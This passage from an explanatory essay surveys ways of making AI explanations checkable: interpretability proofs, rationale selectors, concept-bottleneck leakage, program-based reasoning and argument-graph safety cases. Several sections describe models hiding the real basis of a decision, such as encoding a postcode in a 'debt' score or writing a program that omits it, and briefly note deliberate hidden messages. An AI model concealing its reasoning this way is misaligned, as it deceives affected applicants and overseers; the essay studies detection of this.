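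The researchers proposed that each model attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to most. They found that attention rises by a factor of about 3.4 when a number increases by one. To test the explanation, they used it to write a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy for each model without running the model on every list. Where the explanation doesn't determine what the model does, the program uses the worst case.

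For example, suppose the explanation implies that the correct answer leads its closest rival by 5 points on some list. If the unexplained parts of the model can change that lead by at most 3 points, the model must be right. If they can change it by 6, the program has to count the list as an error, even if the model gets it right. A poor explanation can therefore lower the guaranteed accuracy but cannot raise it above the true accuracy.

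Gross and colleagues tried 102 such proof strategies, including these:

| Strategy | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every list | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Use a small part of the explanation | 95.31% | 2²⁵ |
| Use the full explanation | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| Use the full explanation, with cruder error estimates | 34.9% | 2²¹ |

The second strategy needs about four million times fewer operations than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Running the model on every list gives the best guarantee but requires no understanding of how the model works, so it doesn't support the explanation. A proof supports the explanation when it is short and the accuracy it guarantees is close to the true accuracy.

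Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used this method to compare rival explanations. They trained 100 networks to predict the result of two successive rearrangements of five objects. A program based on an earlier explanation could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any network. A program based on their own explanation guaranteed an average of 50.4%, and the check took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair of rearrangements.

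Few networks had a guarantee near the average. It was close to 100% for about half of them and 0% for most of the others. Many of the networks with poor results turned out to work differently from how the explanation described, so the test revealed gaps that the researchers had missed. But they caution that a low guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the earlier explanation contained correct observations and their worst-case assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary.

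In larger models, worst-case errors accumulate. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a bound on the error after each layer:

error after the layer ≤ K × error before it + new error

Here K limits how much the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound on the total error is 0.01 after one layer, 0.03 after two and 10.23 after ten. The actual errors may largely cancel out, but we can't assume this in a proof without a reason.

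The same paper shows how to generate these proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that finds recurring patterns of activity across a model's layers. Previously, researchers had to write a proof by hand for each model and task. On a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, the method gave meaningful bounds for individual layers of one type, but not for the full model.

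In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) certify that a circuit (a selected part of a network) gives almost the same outputs as the whole network. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then use a verifier to check whether the two outputs can differ by more than a set amount. In their experiments on image classifiers, circuits that other methods had tested only on sample inputs stopped matching the network after tiny changes to those inputs.

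### What a proof establishes and what readers infer

Even a certified circuit can mislead readers. In a toy example from Hadad and colleagues, a network returns its second input, x₂. One circuit has three components, which produce x₂, x₁ and x₁, and combines them with "exclusive or", so the two copies of x₁ cancel out. The certificate covers only the removal of single components, and removing any one does give wrong answers. A reader may conclude that the network needs all three, but the circuit stays correct when both copies of x₁ are removed.

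A similar problem arises when someone translates an idea into a formal statement. *PastaLean* (Gupta, Markopoulos and Gadgil, 2026) points out that if the translation is wrong, a program can satisfy the formal specification and still not do what people intended. For example, if the specification of a sorting program requires only that its output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

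PastaLean translates Python programs into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. People also write the specification in Python, where they can check it more easily, and the same fixed software translates both the program and the specification. If a language model did the translating, it might turn a faulty Python program into a correct Lean one, and the proof would be about the wrong program.

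Even with a fixed translator, a theorem about the translated program may not hold for the program that people run. Python stores most fractions approximately, so 0.1 + 0.2 doesn't exactly equal 0.3. PastaLean uses exact real numbers in the version it produces for proofs, which makes the equation true, and keeps the approximate numbers in a second version for running and testing.

Two recent results about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, show how easily readers can confuse theorems. The equations include a term f for any outside force on the fluid. In September 2026, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*, OpenAI published a machine-checked proof that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof that this can happen with no outside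 force, which Terence Tao discusses in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026). It also has a machine-checkable version. The two statements are:

- **September:** For some starting flow and some smooth force f, the speed becomes infinite.
- **November:** For some starting flow, the speed becomes infinite with f = 0.

The second statement implies the first, because a force of zero is smooth, but the first doesn't imply the second. Someone who read in September that "fluid equations can blow up" might have concluded that this could happen in a fluid with no outside force acting on it. That turned out to be true, but the September proof gave no reason to believe it. A checker can't catch this mistake, because the proof is valid and the reader has misunderstood what it proves. Neither theorem shows that real water can reach infinite speeds, since the equations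 are only a model of it.

The lender's letter can cause the same kind of confusion. The certificate for A proves that the system refuses every applicant with a listed postcode. A may take "because of a listed postcode" to mean that they would be accepted if they moved to an unlisted one. That is true for A, since high debt alone isn't enough for refusal. But B could receive a letter with the same certified reason, move, and be refused again because of high debt and low income.

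## Explanations that produce the answer they explain

The certificates in the previous section support answers that a system has already reached. Another approach splits the system into one part that writes an explanation and another that computes the answer from that explanation alone.

Suppose two clerks handle a loan application. The first reads the whole file and writes a note, and the second decides from the note alone. If the first writes "high debt" and the second refuses the loan, only the note can have influenced the second clerk. But the first clerk may have written "high debt" because of the applicant's postcode. In AI systems, the note can be a selection of words from the input, a list of named concepts or a computer program.

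### Selecting words before predicting

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) describes a system of this kind that predicts beer ratings from written reviews. One neural network, the selector, picks some of the words in a review. Another, the predictor, receives only those words and estimates the reviewer's rating for one aspect of the beer, such as its appearance.

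Nobody tells the selector which words matter. The two networks train together to minimize a cost:

cost = prediction error + λ₁ × words selected + λ₂ × switches

A switch is a place where a selected word stands next to an unselected one. λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights on length and fragmentation. Six words in one phrase cause at most two switches, while six scattered words can cause twelve, so training favors a few short phrases that still allow a good prediction. For appearance, the system selected about 14% of the words, and 96.3% of those came from sentences that people had labeled as about appearance.

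Training both networks together is difficult, and results can vary a lot from run to run. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, proposed a simpler method called FRESH:

1. Train a model on the full texts and use it to score the importance of each word.
2. Keep the words or the passage with the highest scores, up to a fixed length.
3. Train a separate classifier that only ever receives the text kept in step 2.

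The importance scores don't have to describe the first model faithfully, because that model doesn't give the final answer. The table shows the best version of FRESH for each task, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1 (macro F1):

| Task | Text kept | Score with kept text | Score with full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a movie review positive? | 30% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Is an answer about a passage true? | 20% | 0.67 | 0.68 |
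| What is a news article about? | 20% | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| What did a medical trial find? | 10% | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Is a single sentence positive? | 20% | 0.81 | 0.90 |

Researchers are still developing the design, mostly with models much smaller than today's chatbots. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, report that a standard language classifier's accuracy on movie reviews fell only from 91.4% to 91.2% when it had to rely on a tenth of the text. The accuracy of a small image classifier fell further, from 96.8% to 79.7%, when it had to rely on 15% of each picture. Training it to imitate a larger model's selections and predictions raised its accuracy to 93.6%.

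### What the guarantee covers

*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) describes the design as ensuring that the selected words were responsible for the classification. That is true of the predictor, because its only input was the selected words. It can't have used a word that the explanation leaves out, though it may have given some of the selected words no weight.

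The guarantee doesn't cover the selector, which reads the whole text. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot readily show why the selector chose a particular passage or how the classifier used it.

Even so, the guarantee can expose bad reasoning. Dai and Goebel imagine a system that predicts cancer from a radiology report and selects only the name of the hospital. A doctor would call this a terrible explanation, but would learn from it not to trust the prediction. They therefore object to grading explanations by their overlap with words that people consider important, and prefer to measure how accurately the system predicts when it can use only a small part of the input.

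### Selectors that make the decision themselves

High accuracy can also be misleading, because the predictor may use the selected text in a way that no person would. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) gives an example. Suppose a selector works out from the full text whether a review is positive, then selects only the last word of a positive review and only the first word of a negative one. The predictor can give the right answer every time by checking only the word's position. The explanation is as short as possible and the predictor did use it, but a reader learns nothing about the review from it.

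In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved that training can reward this behavior. If the input determines the answer and there are at least as many features as possible answers, the optimal solution selects at most one feature. The selector can assign a different feature to each answer, then select the feature for the answer it has reached.

This also happened in practice. A method called L2X identified handwritten digits correctly 96.0% of the time from a single pixel out of 784. One pixel reveals very little about a digit, but the choice of pixel can carry log₂ 784 ≈ 9.6 bits, and identifying one of ten digits takes only log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits.

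To find out how much the pixels themselves revealed, Jethani and colleagues trained an independent predictor on randomly chosen pixels. Random choices contain no code, so this predictor could learn only what the pixels normally indicate. They then gave it the pixels that each method had selected:

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with the independent predictor |
|---|---|---|
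| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Guessing would give about 10% accuracy, so the pixel L2X selected was almost useless to a predictor that hadn't learned the code. The researchers' remedy, REAL-X, trains its predictor on random selections from the start, so the selector and predictor can't develop a code together. Its accuracy was only modestly below the 97.8% reached by a model that used the whole image.

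The evidence for text is weaker. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) trained a separate classifier to guess a system's answer from only the positions of the words the system selected. For movie reviews, where chance is 50%, the classifier was right 69.1% of the time with the design of Lei and colleagues and 54.2% with FRESH. The lower figure makes sense because FRESH doesn't reward its selector for helping the final classifier. But Jacovi and Goldberg caution that these results don't prove that the predictors used the positions. A selector might, for example, pick more words from positive reviews because those reviews contain more praise.

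Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, trained a selector only to pick about 10% of the words in beer reviews, not to help the predictor. The predictor still learned to classify the training reviews from those words with about 95% accuracy. A model trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same words, so they contained little real evidence. But the predictor did much worse on new reviews, which suggests that it had largely memorized accidental patterns. L2X's failure was different, because its code worked on images the system had never seen.

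Liu and colleagues' remedy adds an attacker, a second selector that looks for words that will make the predictor give the wrong answer. The predictor then learns to treat those words as uninformative. In nine comparisons on beer reviews, this increased the overlap between the selected words and those people had marked as relevant by up to 9 points, and never reduced accuracy. They ran each comparison only once, and Dai and Goebel distrust this kind of overlap measure. But Liu and colleagues have a good reason to use it, since L2X's single-pixel explanation would score very well on accuracy alone.

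### Using an explanation and being explained by it

A selection can be misleading even if the predictor interprets it exactly as a person would. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but says the writer was "disappointed" by how short it was. The selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, so it classifies the review as negative, then passes only the word "disappointed" to the predictor. The predictor interprets the word in its ordinary sense and outputs "negative".

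The predictor used the explanation, but the explanation doesn't account for the system's answer. If the review had been about Hawaii, the selector would have chosen other words and the answer would have been "positive". Similarly, a lender's selector could pass on "high debt" because the applicant has a listed postcode. The applicant would then be refused because of the postcode, even though the predictor never received it.

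These two failures need different tests. Giving the selected words to someone who knows only their ordinary meaning can reveal a code. Jain and colleagues similarly asked people to classify movie reviews from selected passages. People were right 92% of the time with passages from FRESH, 84% with random passages, and 99% with passages chosen by people. This test would not catch "disappointed", which any reader would take as negative. Catching it requires changing "Iran" in the full review and checking whether the final answer changes.

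A selector can also hide the feature that determines which evidence matters. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain who have a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury. If the result is abnormal, heart scans may be the best guide to the patient's risk of death. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can read the troponin result, pass on the appropriate scan and leave out the blood test. In artificial data with this structure, earlier methods selected the deciding feature in 24% to 62% of cases, while REAL-X always selected it.

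*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) proposes a stricter remedy, which is to stop the selector from seeing the whole input. The selector uncovers features one at a time, choosing each using only the values it has already uncovered, and can't cover any of them up again. A lender's selector might uncover debt, find that it is high, and uncover income next. It couldn't use the postcode without uncovering it, and then the postcode would appear in the explanation. The paper proves that such a selector cannot encode the values of features it never selected.

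Jacovi and Goldberg suggest replacing the two-part design with one in which the predictor reads the full text and answers first. The selector then looks for words that lead the same predictor to the same answer on their own. This doesn't reduce accuracy, because the selection happens after the answer. It also supports a weaker claim: the words are evidence for the answer, but other words may have mattered more.

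### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Single words or pixels don't always make a helpful explanation. A concept bottleneck model instead predicts concepts that people have named, such as a bird's wing color, and computes its answer from those. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as making predictions easier to interpret, and leakage as the main threat to that aim. Leakage is information that passes through the bottleneck but isn't part of the concepts' stated meanings.

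How much information a concept can leak depends on how many values it can take. A yes-or-no concept carries at most 1 bit. Many models use scores, and a score with 100 possible values can carry log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits. A score labeled "debt" could use 50 values for high debt and the other 50 for debt that isn't high, which is enough to also identify one of 50 postcode areas.

Suppose a lender's model has concepts for debt and income but none for postcode. The training data follow the earlier rule, which refuses anyone with a listed postcode and anyone with both high debt and low income. To predict these decisions well, the model might learn debt scores like these:

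| Debt | Postcode | "Debt" score |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Not listed | 0.10 |
| Low | Listed | 0.20 |
| High | Not listed | 0.80 |
| High | Listed | 0.90 |

If scores above 0.5 count as "high", the model is right about every applicant's debt. But its second part can refuse everyone with a score of 0.20 or 0.90. An applicant who sees "debt: 0.90" will think the problem is an unusually large debt.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage, called task leakage, as

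I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here C is the true concept, Ĉ is the model's version of it, and Y is the answer. I(C; Y) is the mutual information, the average number of bits that knowing C provides about Y. Suppose high debt, low income and a listed postcode are independent, and each applies to half of the applicants. True debt then provides 0.049 bits about the decision, and the scores in the table provide 0.704. The difference, about 0.66 bits, comes from the postcode.

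Training can produce such scores without anyone intending it, because they make the predictions more accurate. A system could in principle also use spare capacity to hide messages deliberately. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes similar extra structure in the scores of models trained to learn two yes-or-no concepts and report whether at least one was true. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model uses the concept "young" to store the name of a basketball team, because the name helps it predict that the person is male.

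### Measuring and preventing leakage

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by retraining a model after giving each image the concept labels of another image, so the labels no longer carry information about the picture or the right answer. If the model still answers well, the information must be passing through the concepts in some other way. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage in this test or in a second one, while an earlier design, LF-CBM, leaked strongly through its continuous scores.

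*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs and measured both task leakage and inter-concept leakage. Inter-concept leakage is how much more information two predicted concepts contain about each other than their true values do.

| Design | Task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Standard concept bottleneck (CBM) | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embeddings (CEM) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
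| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 |

Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences may not mean much. ECBM looks best by far, but only because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so the extra information doesn't have to pass through the bottleneck. A low leakage score is reassuring only if the answer depends on the concepts.

The most direct remedy is to round every concept to yes or no. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that do this, called hard concept bottlenecks. In the lender's model, 0.80 and 0.90 would both become "yes", which would remove the difference that carried the postcode. The model could then pass on the postcode only by getting some applicants' debt wrong, which a comparison with their files would reveal.

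But this makes the model less accurate if the list of concepts is incomplete. If two applicants have high debt and adequate income but only one has a listed postcode, the lender's rule refuses that one and accepts the other. With only yes-or-no answers for debt and income, the model has to treat them alike, so it will get one wrong. Concept embeddings, which replace each score with a list of numbers, were meant to ease this trade-off, but they tend to increase leakage, according to the same paper.

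Some models instead add an open route around the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* warns that closing that route can substantially reduce a model's accuracy. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) treats well-controlled task leakage as useful when the concepts are insufficient, but inter-concept leakage as always undesirable. For the lender, adding a postcode concept would be more honest. The model would lose no accuracy, and applicants would see what had counted against them.

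A model can report exactly how much each concept contributed to a prediction without showing which words produced the concept's score. *SAE-Audit* (2026) tests such a model, which multiplies each concept's score by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The paper traces the model's explanations to passages in 250 plans for medical trials and compares those passages with the ones two large language models cited for their own predictions. If the cited passages matter, deleting them should change a prediction more than deleting random ones. By this test, the concept model's explanations were more faithful than either language model's for predicting whether a trial would be completed, but no better for predicting the number of participants.

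### Turning questions into programs

The note between the two parts can also be a program. According to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024), Lyu and colleagues proposed this in 2023 as Faithful Chain-of-Thought. A language model translates a question into a formal language, such as Python, and ordinary software then works out the answer.

In the earlier problem, Joseph spent $500 in May and $60 less in June. The language model writes a program that computes 500 + (500 − 60), and the computer runs it and returns 940. Because the answer comes from running the program, the program can't describe one calculation while the computer performs another. In the typed proofs of the previous section, a checker instead examined steps that a model had written alongside its answer.

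*Logic-LM* (2023) applies the same idea to logic puzzles. A language model translates the puzzle into symbols, and a solver derives the answer by fixed rules. According to the paper, the reasoning is guaranteed to be faithful as long as the translation is correct. If the model had translated Joseph's problem as 500 + 60, the computer would have returned 560. That program would still be a faithful record of how the computer got 560, and a reader could find the mistake in it more easily than in a bare answer. But it wouldn't show why the model translated the question that way.

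A more recent system, *SymbolLKG* (2026), sends error messages back to the language model, which revises the program until it runs or time runs out. The paper describes the result as a rigorous formal proof or a logically valid solution. This is true of the translated problem, but the error messages don't show whether the translation matches the question. The program for 500 + 60, for example, runs without errors whether or not the question calls for that sum.

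A language model can also decide on an answer first and then write a program that produces it. In the extreme case, the program is just "print 940". With a loan application, the model could decide to refuse because of a listed postcode, then write a program for that applicant that refuses anyone with high debt. Running the program would produce a refusal, but the postcode would appear nowhere in it.

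The lender can make this harder by requiring one program for all applicants, written before the model reads any files. A program that refused everyone with high debt would also refuse people the lender wants to accept, and the lender would notice. To treat applicants differently because of their postcodes, the program would have to mention postcodes or something closely related to them. But if a language model also reads each file and fills in the value for "debt", that value can carry information about the postcode, just as a concept score can.

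## Argument graphs

Running a program can explain an answer only if a computer can calculate the answer. Many explanations instead give arguments, such as "the system is safe because it passed its tests". An argument graph leaves the statements in an argument in ordinary language but restricts how they connect. Each box contains a statement, and each arrow has one of a few fixed meanings, usually "supports" or "attacks".

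### Support graphs

Engineers use support graphs in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), set out in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), is a common notation for argument graphs. Claims are called goals, and evidence is called solutions. A strategy explains how smaller goals together support a larger one, and other boxes give context, assumptions and justifications. According to *Syntax in YAML*, the documentation of a tool for drawing these graphs, only goals, strategies and solutions can support another box. A writer therefore can't link an assumption to a goal as its support,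 but can still type the assumption into a solution box.

The tool requires every box to have text but makes support optional, which is convenient for drafts. A finished safety case could follow two stricter rules:

- Every goal and every strategy has at least one box supporting it.
- No chain of support leads back to where it started.

Together these rules guarantee that every claim has a chain of support ending in evidence. Suppose a walk starts at any goal and moves repeatedly from the current box to one that supports it. The second rule prevents a return to an earlier box, so in a finite graph the walk must end. The first rule prevents it from ending at a goal or strategy, so it ends at a solution.

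Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, note that constrained decoding cannot enforce the rule against loops, because that rule concerns the graph as a whole. A language can prevent loops by placing each supporting box inside the box it supports, as in an indented outline. No box can contain itself, so a loop is impossible to draw, much as Euler's circles make contradictions impossible. But a writer can still argue in a circle by rewording a claim, for example by supporting "the system is safe" with "the system poses no danger".

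A program can also check a finished graph for loops. Bąba and Chudziak compared such a checker with a language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, using human-made graphs of 112 short texts. They damaged copies of the graphs, for example by adding a loop or a link to a missing box. The model caught 97% of the 70 loops, but it wrongly flagged 11 of the 112 undamaged graphs and gave inconsistent results on 6% of them over three runs. By design, the checker makes neither kind of error, and it took about a millisecond per graph, while the model took almost three seconds. None of the graphs had more than ten boxes, so the model might miss more loops in larger ones.

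### Attack graphs

Basic support graphs have no place for objections. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed graphs in which every arrow means "attacks". A procedure called grounded semantics determines which arguments to accept from the arrows alone, whatever the boxes say. As Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, describe it, the procedure starts with an empty set of accepted arguments:

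E₀ = ∅

Eₖ₊₁ = all arguments that Eₖ defends

A set of arguments defends an argument if, for each of the argument's attackers, some member of the set attacks that attacker. The procedure starts with the empty set and, at each step, adds every argument that the current set defends. Arguments with no attackers therefore enter at the first step. The procedure stops when a step adds nothing.

Suppose a developer's graph contains three arguments:

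- **A:** The system is safe.
- **B:** The test data leaked, so the system had seen the questions in advance.
- **C:** An audit found no leak.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. A critic then adds a fourth argument, D, which attacks C: "The audit checked the wrong files."

| Step | Accepted without D | Accepted with D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | C | D |
| 2 | A, C | B, D |
| 3 | A, C | B, D |

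Suppose B attacks A and C attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so the procedure accepts C first and then accepts A, because C defends A against B. If we add an argument D that attacks C, and nothing attacks D, the procedure accepts D first and then accepts B, because D defends B against C. It now rejects A because B, which it has accepted, attacks A.

When the procedure stops, the accepted set attacks every argument that attacks one of its members, so no accepted argument has an unanswered attack. The writer draws the arrows but can't choose the labels. An argument can't gain acceptance merely by attacking its own attacker. If two experts contradict each other and the graph contains nothing else, neither argument enters at step 1, and both remain undecided.

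But the graph without D is also well formed, so a developer who knows the audit checked the wrong files can leave D out, and the procedure will accept A. The developer could also keep D and add a fifth argument that attacks it: "The audit checked the right files." The rules don't require evidence for this reply, and nothing attacks it, so the procedure accepts it, then C, then A.

The critic's version has a similar weakness. D undermines the audit but doesn't show that any data leaked. The procedure accepts B anyway, because it accepts any argument whose attackers have all been defeated.

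| Graph | Impossible to state | Still well formed |
|---|---|---|
| Support graph with the two stricter rules | A claim with no chain to evidence; a loop of support | A claim with irrelevant evidence |
| Attack graph with grounded semantics | An accepted claim with an unanswered attack | A claim with no evidence that nobody has attacked |

The two kinds of rule could work together. The 2021 version of the GSN standard added notation for counter-arguments, and the drawing tool offers counter goals and counter solutions.

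### Faults in real safety cases

A safety case can satisfy the rules for support and still contain faulty reasoning. For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues chose three of eight publicly available safety cases because people without specialist knowledge could analyze them. Two of the researchers read each case independently, then agreed on which of their objections identified faulty reasoning.

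| Safety case | Part reviewed | Found by reviewer A | Found by reviewer B | Agreed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically | 9 pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 22 pages of prose | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing all European airspace as one system | 2 pages of GSN | 10 | 8 | 14 |

The most common fault was support that didn't bear on the claim. In the first case, four boxes supported a claim that the design of flight crews' training was valid. Three of them contained only statements that someone had specified parts of the training, which don't show that the design works. In the third case, the argument for the safety of the whole airspace relied on the safety of each region and left out what happens when an aircraft crosses from one region to another. Both arguments would pass a check of the arrows because they have support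 in the right places.

The totals imply that only eight of the 45 agreed faults were flagged by both reviewers. This overstates their disagreement, because reviewer A stopped marking one faulty inference after its first few appearances. Even so, they flagged entirely different examples of ambiguous language in the first case.

This study provides almost no evidence on whether readers find more errors in a graph than in prose. The prose case had the fewest faults, but it covered a different subject, and both airspace cases were preliminary. A fair test would randomly assign readers to graph or prose versions of the same faulty arguments and count the faults they find. The syllogism experiments with Euler diagrams are encouraging, but those arguments had only two premises, and the diagrams showed the content of each premise, which GSN leaves in prose.

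### Checking arguments with formal logic

Some researchers want to translate the text in the boxes into formal logic so a program can check whether each conclusion follows. In *Formal Assurance Arguments* (2015), Graydon asked whether this helps. He searched four digital libraries and selected twenty papers that proposed formalizing arguments about safety, security or similar properties. None gave substantial evidence of a benefit. Only one person selected and read the papers, so the survey may have missed some evidence.

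Graydon also argues that formal logic would not catch the faults that people actually find. His example is a valid proof about the fictional Desert Bank:

1. Desert Bank is a bank.
2. Banks are next to rivers.
3. Therefore, Desert Bank is next to a river.

The proof uses "bank" in two senses, but a program treats both uses as the same symbol and accepts the proof. A formal fallacy would remain visible if meaningless symbols replaced the words, and none of the seven kinds of fault in the three safety cases is strictly formal. A writer can also add a bad inference as a premise. For example, if a writer states the rule "code that passes review and testing meets its deadlines", a checker will apply it, although review and testing may not have measured the program's speed.

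Formalization can also make safety cases harder to understand, because many of the managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors who need to read them have never studied formal logic. Graydon warns that if these readers misunderstand the argument, the system could become less safe.

Defenders of formal arguments don't claim that a checker can replace human judgment. John Rushby, two of whose papers are in the survey, proposed formalizing only the parts of an argument that suit it, which would leave experts more time for the rest. Reviewers could also remove an assumption and see whether the proof still works. Rushby reported that theorem provers had found subtle flaws in his own proofs, but agreed that only experiments could show whether the approach helps with safety cases. Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues (2019) defend machine-checked logic as a way to test whether a safety case is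 consistent and well founded, but acknowledge that safety cases are mainly for people to read.

Another reply is that each of the two reviewers missed many of the problems the other found, so they could have missed formal errors too. Graydon accepts that nobody knew how often human reviewers miss such errors. His argument is therefore stronger as a warning about what a checker can't find than as evidence that it would find nothing.

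### Safety cases for AI

Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute has published templates and sketches for them. Many of these use the Claims–Arguments–Evidence notation. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) explains that an argument in this notation is a rule that connects the evidence to the claim.

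Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering, criticize a template that links evidence directly to the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", without an argument connecting them. The missing argument might be "a system that fails these tests cannot carry out a novel cyberattack". If the format required this step, it could still be false, but reviewers could see and dispute it.

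Many AI safety cases rest on failed attempts to find a dangerous ability. Such reasoning can be sound. In Graydon's example, someone who has looked inside a garage and seen no car can conclude that there isn't one. But the conclusion is only as reliable as the search. A thorough search for dangerous abilities and a careless one could produce graphs with the same shape, so no rule about arrows can distinguish them.

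Feakins and colleagues also object that these cases concentrate on tests before release. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, and that tests are only part of the safety argument. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a formality that confirms a decision. They base their criticism on published proposals, so it doesn't show how often this happens inside AI companies.

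### Graphs that determine the answer

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) describes ArgLLM, a system in which the graph determines the answer, whereas a safety case supports a decision that people make. A language model writes arguments for and against a claim and gives each a score from 0 to 1. A fixed formula then computes the strength of the claim, and the system answers "true" if the result is above 0.5.

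With one supporting argument of strength s, one attacking argument of strength a, and a starting score b for the claim, the formula is

strength = b + (1 − b)(s − a) if s ≥ a

strength = b − b(a − s) if a > s

One example is the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The supporting argument scored 0.85 and the attacking argument 0.70. If the claim starts at a neutral 0.5, its strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575, so the answer is "true". Dung's rules would require another argument to counter the attack, and the graph has none, but here the claim is accepted because the supporting argument scored higher.

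Users can change an argument's score and see the effect. In one example, a user noticed bad reasoning in an attacking argument and lowered its score from 0.9 to 0.5, which correctly changed the answer from "false" to "true". Freedman and colleagues prove that raising the score of an argument on the claim's side can never make the claim weaker.

The answer follows from the graph, but the graph includes the starting score. In the Kepler example, the system reported a strength of 0.75, not 0.575. Under the formula, the claim must have started at about 0.71, so most of its margin above 0.5 came not from the arguments but from the model's starting score, and the graph contains no reason for that score.

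This initial opinion also accounts for much of the system's accuracy. On claims from medical exams, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time when it answered directly and 83% when it used a graph and set the starting score itself. With a neutral starting score, its accuracy fell to 74%. For graphs with one supporter and one attacker, the neutral score gave lower accuracy in 21 of 22 comparisons across all models and datasets.

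Han and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used models to predict the outcomes of debates and discussions. ArgLLM with a neutral starting score was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 74.4% for a direct answer. Their own system was right 78.4% of the time, but it took its starting score from a second model that had read the whole debate and was right 77.0% of the time on its own.

*Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026), by Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, always starts the claim at 0.5, so the answer depends only on the arguments and their scores. The answer is "uncertain" if the claim's final strength is between one third and two thirds, as it would be for Kepler at 0.575. To recover accuracy, the researchers trained a separate model to score the arguments and tested it on 750 claims. In a second test, GPT-5 wrote arguments in descending order of quality,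 and the researchers measured how well the model's scores agreed with that order, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

| Source of the scores | Correct answers | Agreement with the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 58.5% | 0.88 |
| Model trained to produce correct answers | 67.7% | 0.71 |
| Model also trained to rank arguments and score paraphrases consistently | 58.4% | 0.92 |

Qwen3-8B, the small model behind the system, was right 63.5% of the time when it answered directly, and 65.9% after training to do so. An argument graph can therefore be competitive with direct answers. But the scores that produced the best answers were the worst measure of argument quality, possibly because the scoring model receives the claim along with each argument. It could learn to give high scores to any argument for a claim it predicts is true, which would be leakage, as in a concept bottleneck. The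 experiment didn't test this explanation, and the extra training slightly improved accuracy on a second set of claims.

Han and colleagues also tried Dung's grounded semantics on conflicting web pages. One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole in a man's esophagus. A headline described a burn, but the article beneath it attributed the hole to vomiting. A model gave the article a higher credibility score than the headline, 0.62 against 0.40, so the system drew an attack from the article to the headline. The procedure rejected the headline, and the system correctly answered "no". If the scores had been reversed, the attack would have run from the headline to the article.

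When the system retrieved ten passages per question, the procedure accepted all of them in 73% to 94% of cases, depending on the dataset. A language model then read every passage, including any rejected ones, and wrote the answer. The procedure guarantees that no accepted passage has an unanswered attack, but the model can still base its answer on a rejected one.

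## True statements that mislead by what they leave out

A developer can mislead readers without writing anything false, for example by leaving a damaging objection out of an argument graph. Most of the rules and checks described so far apply only to what someone has written, so they don't catch such omissions.

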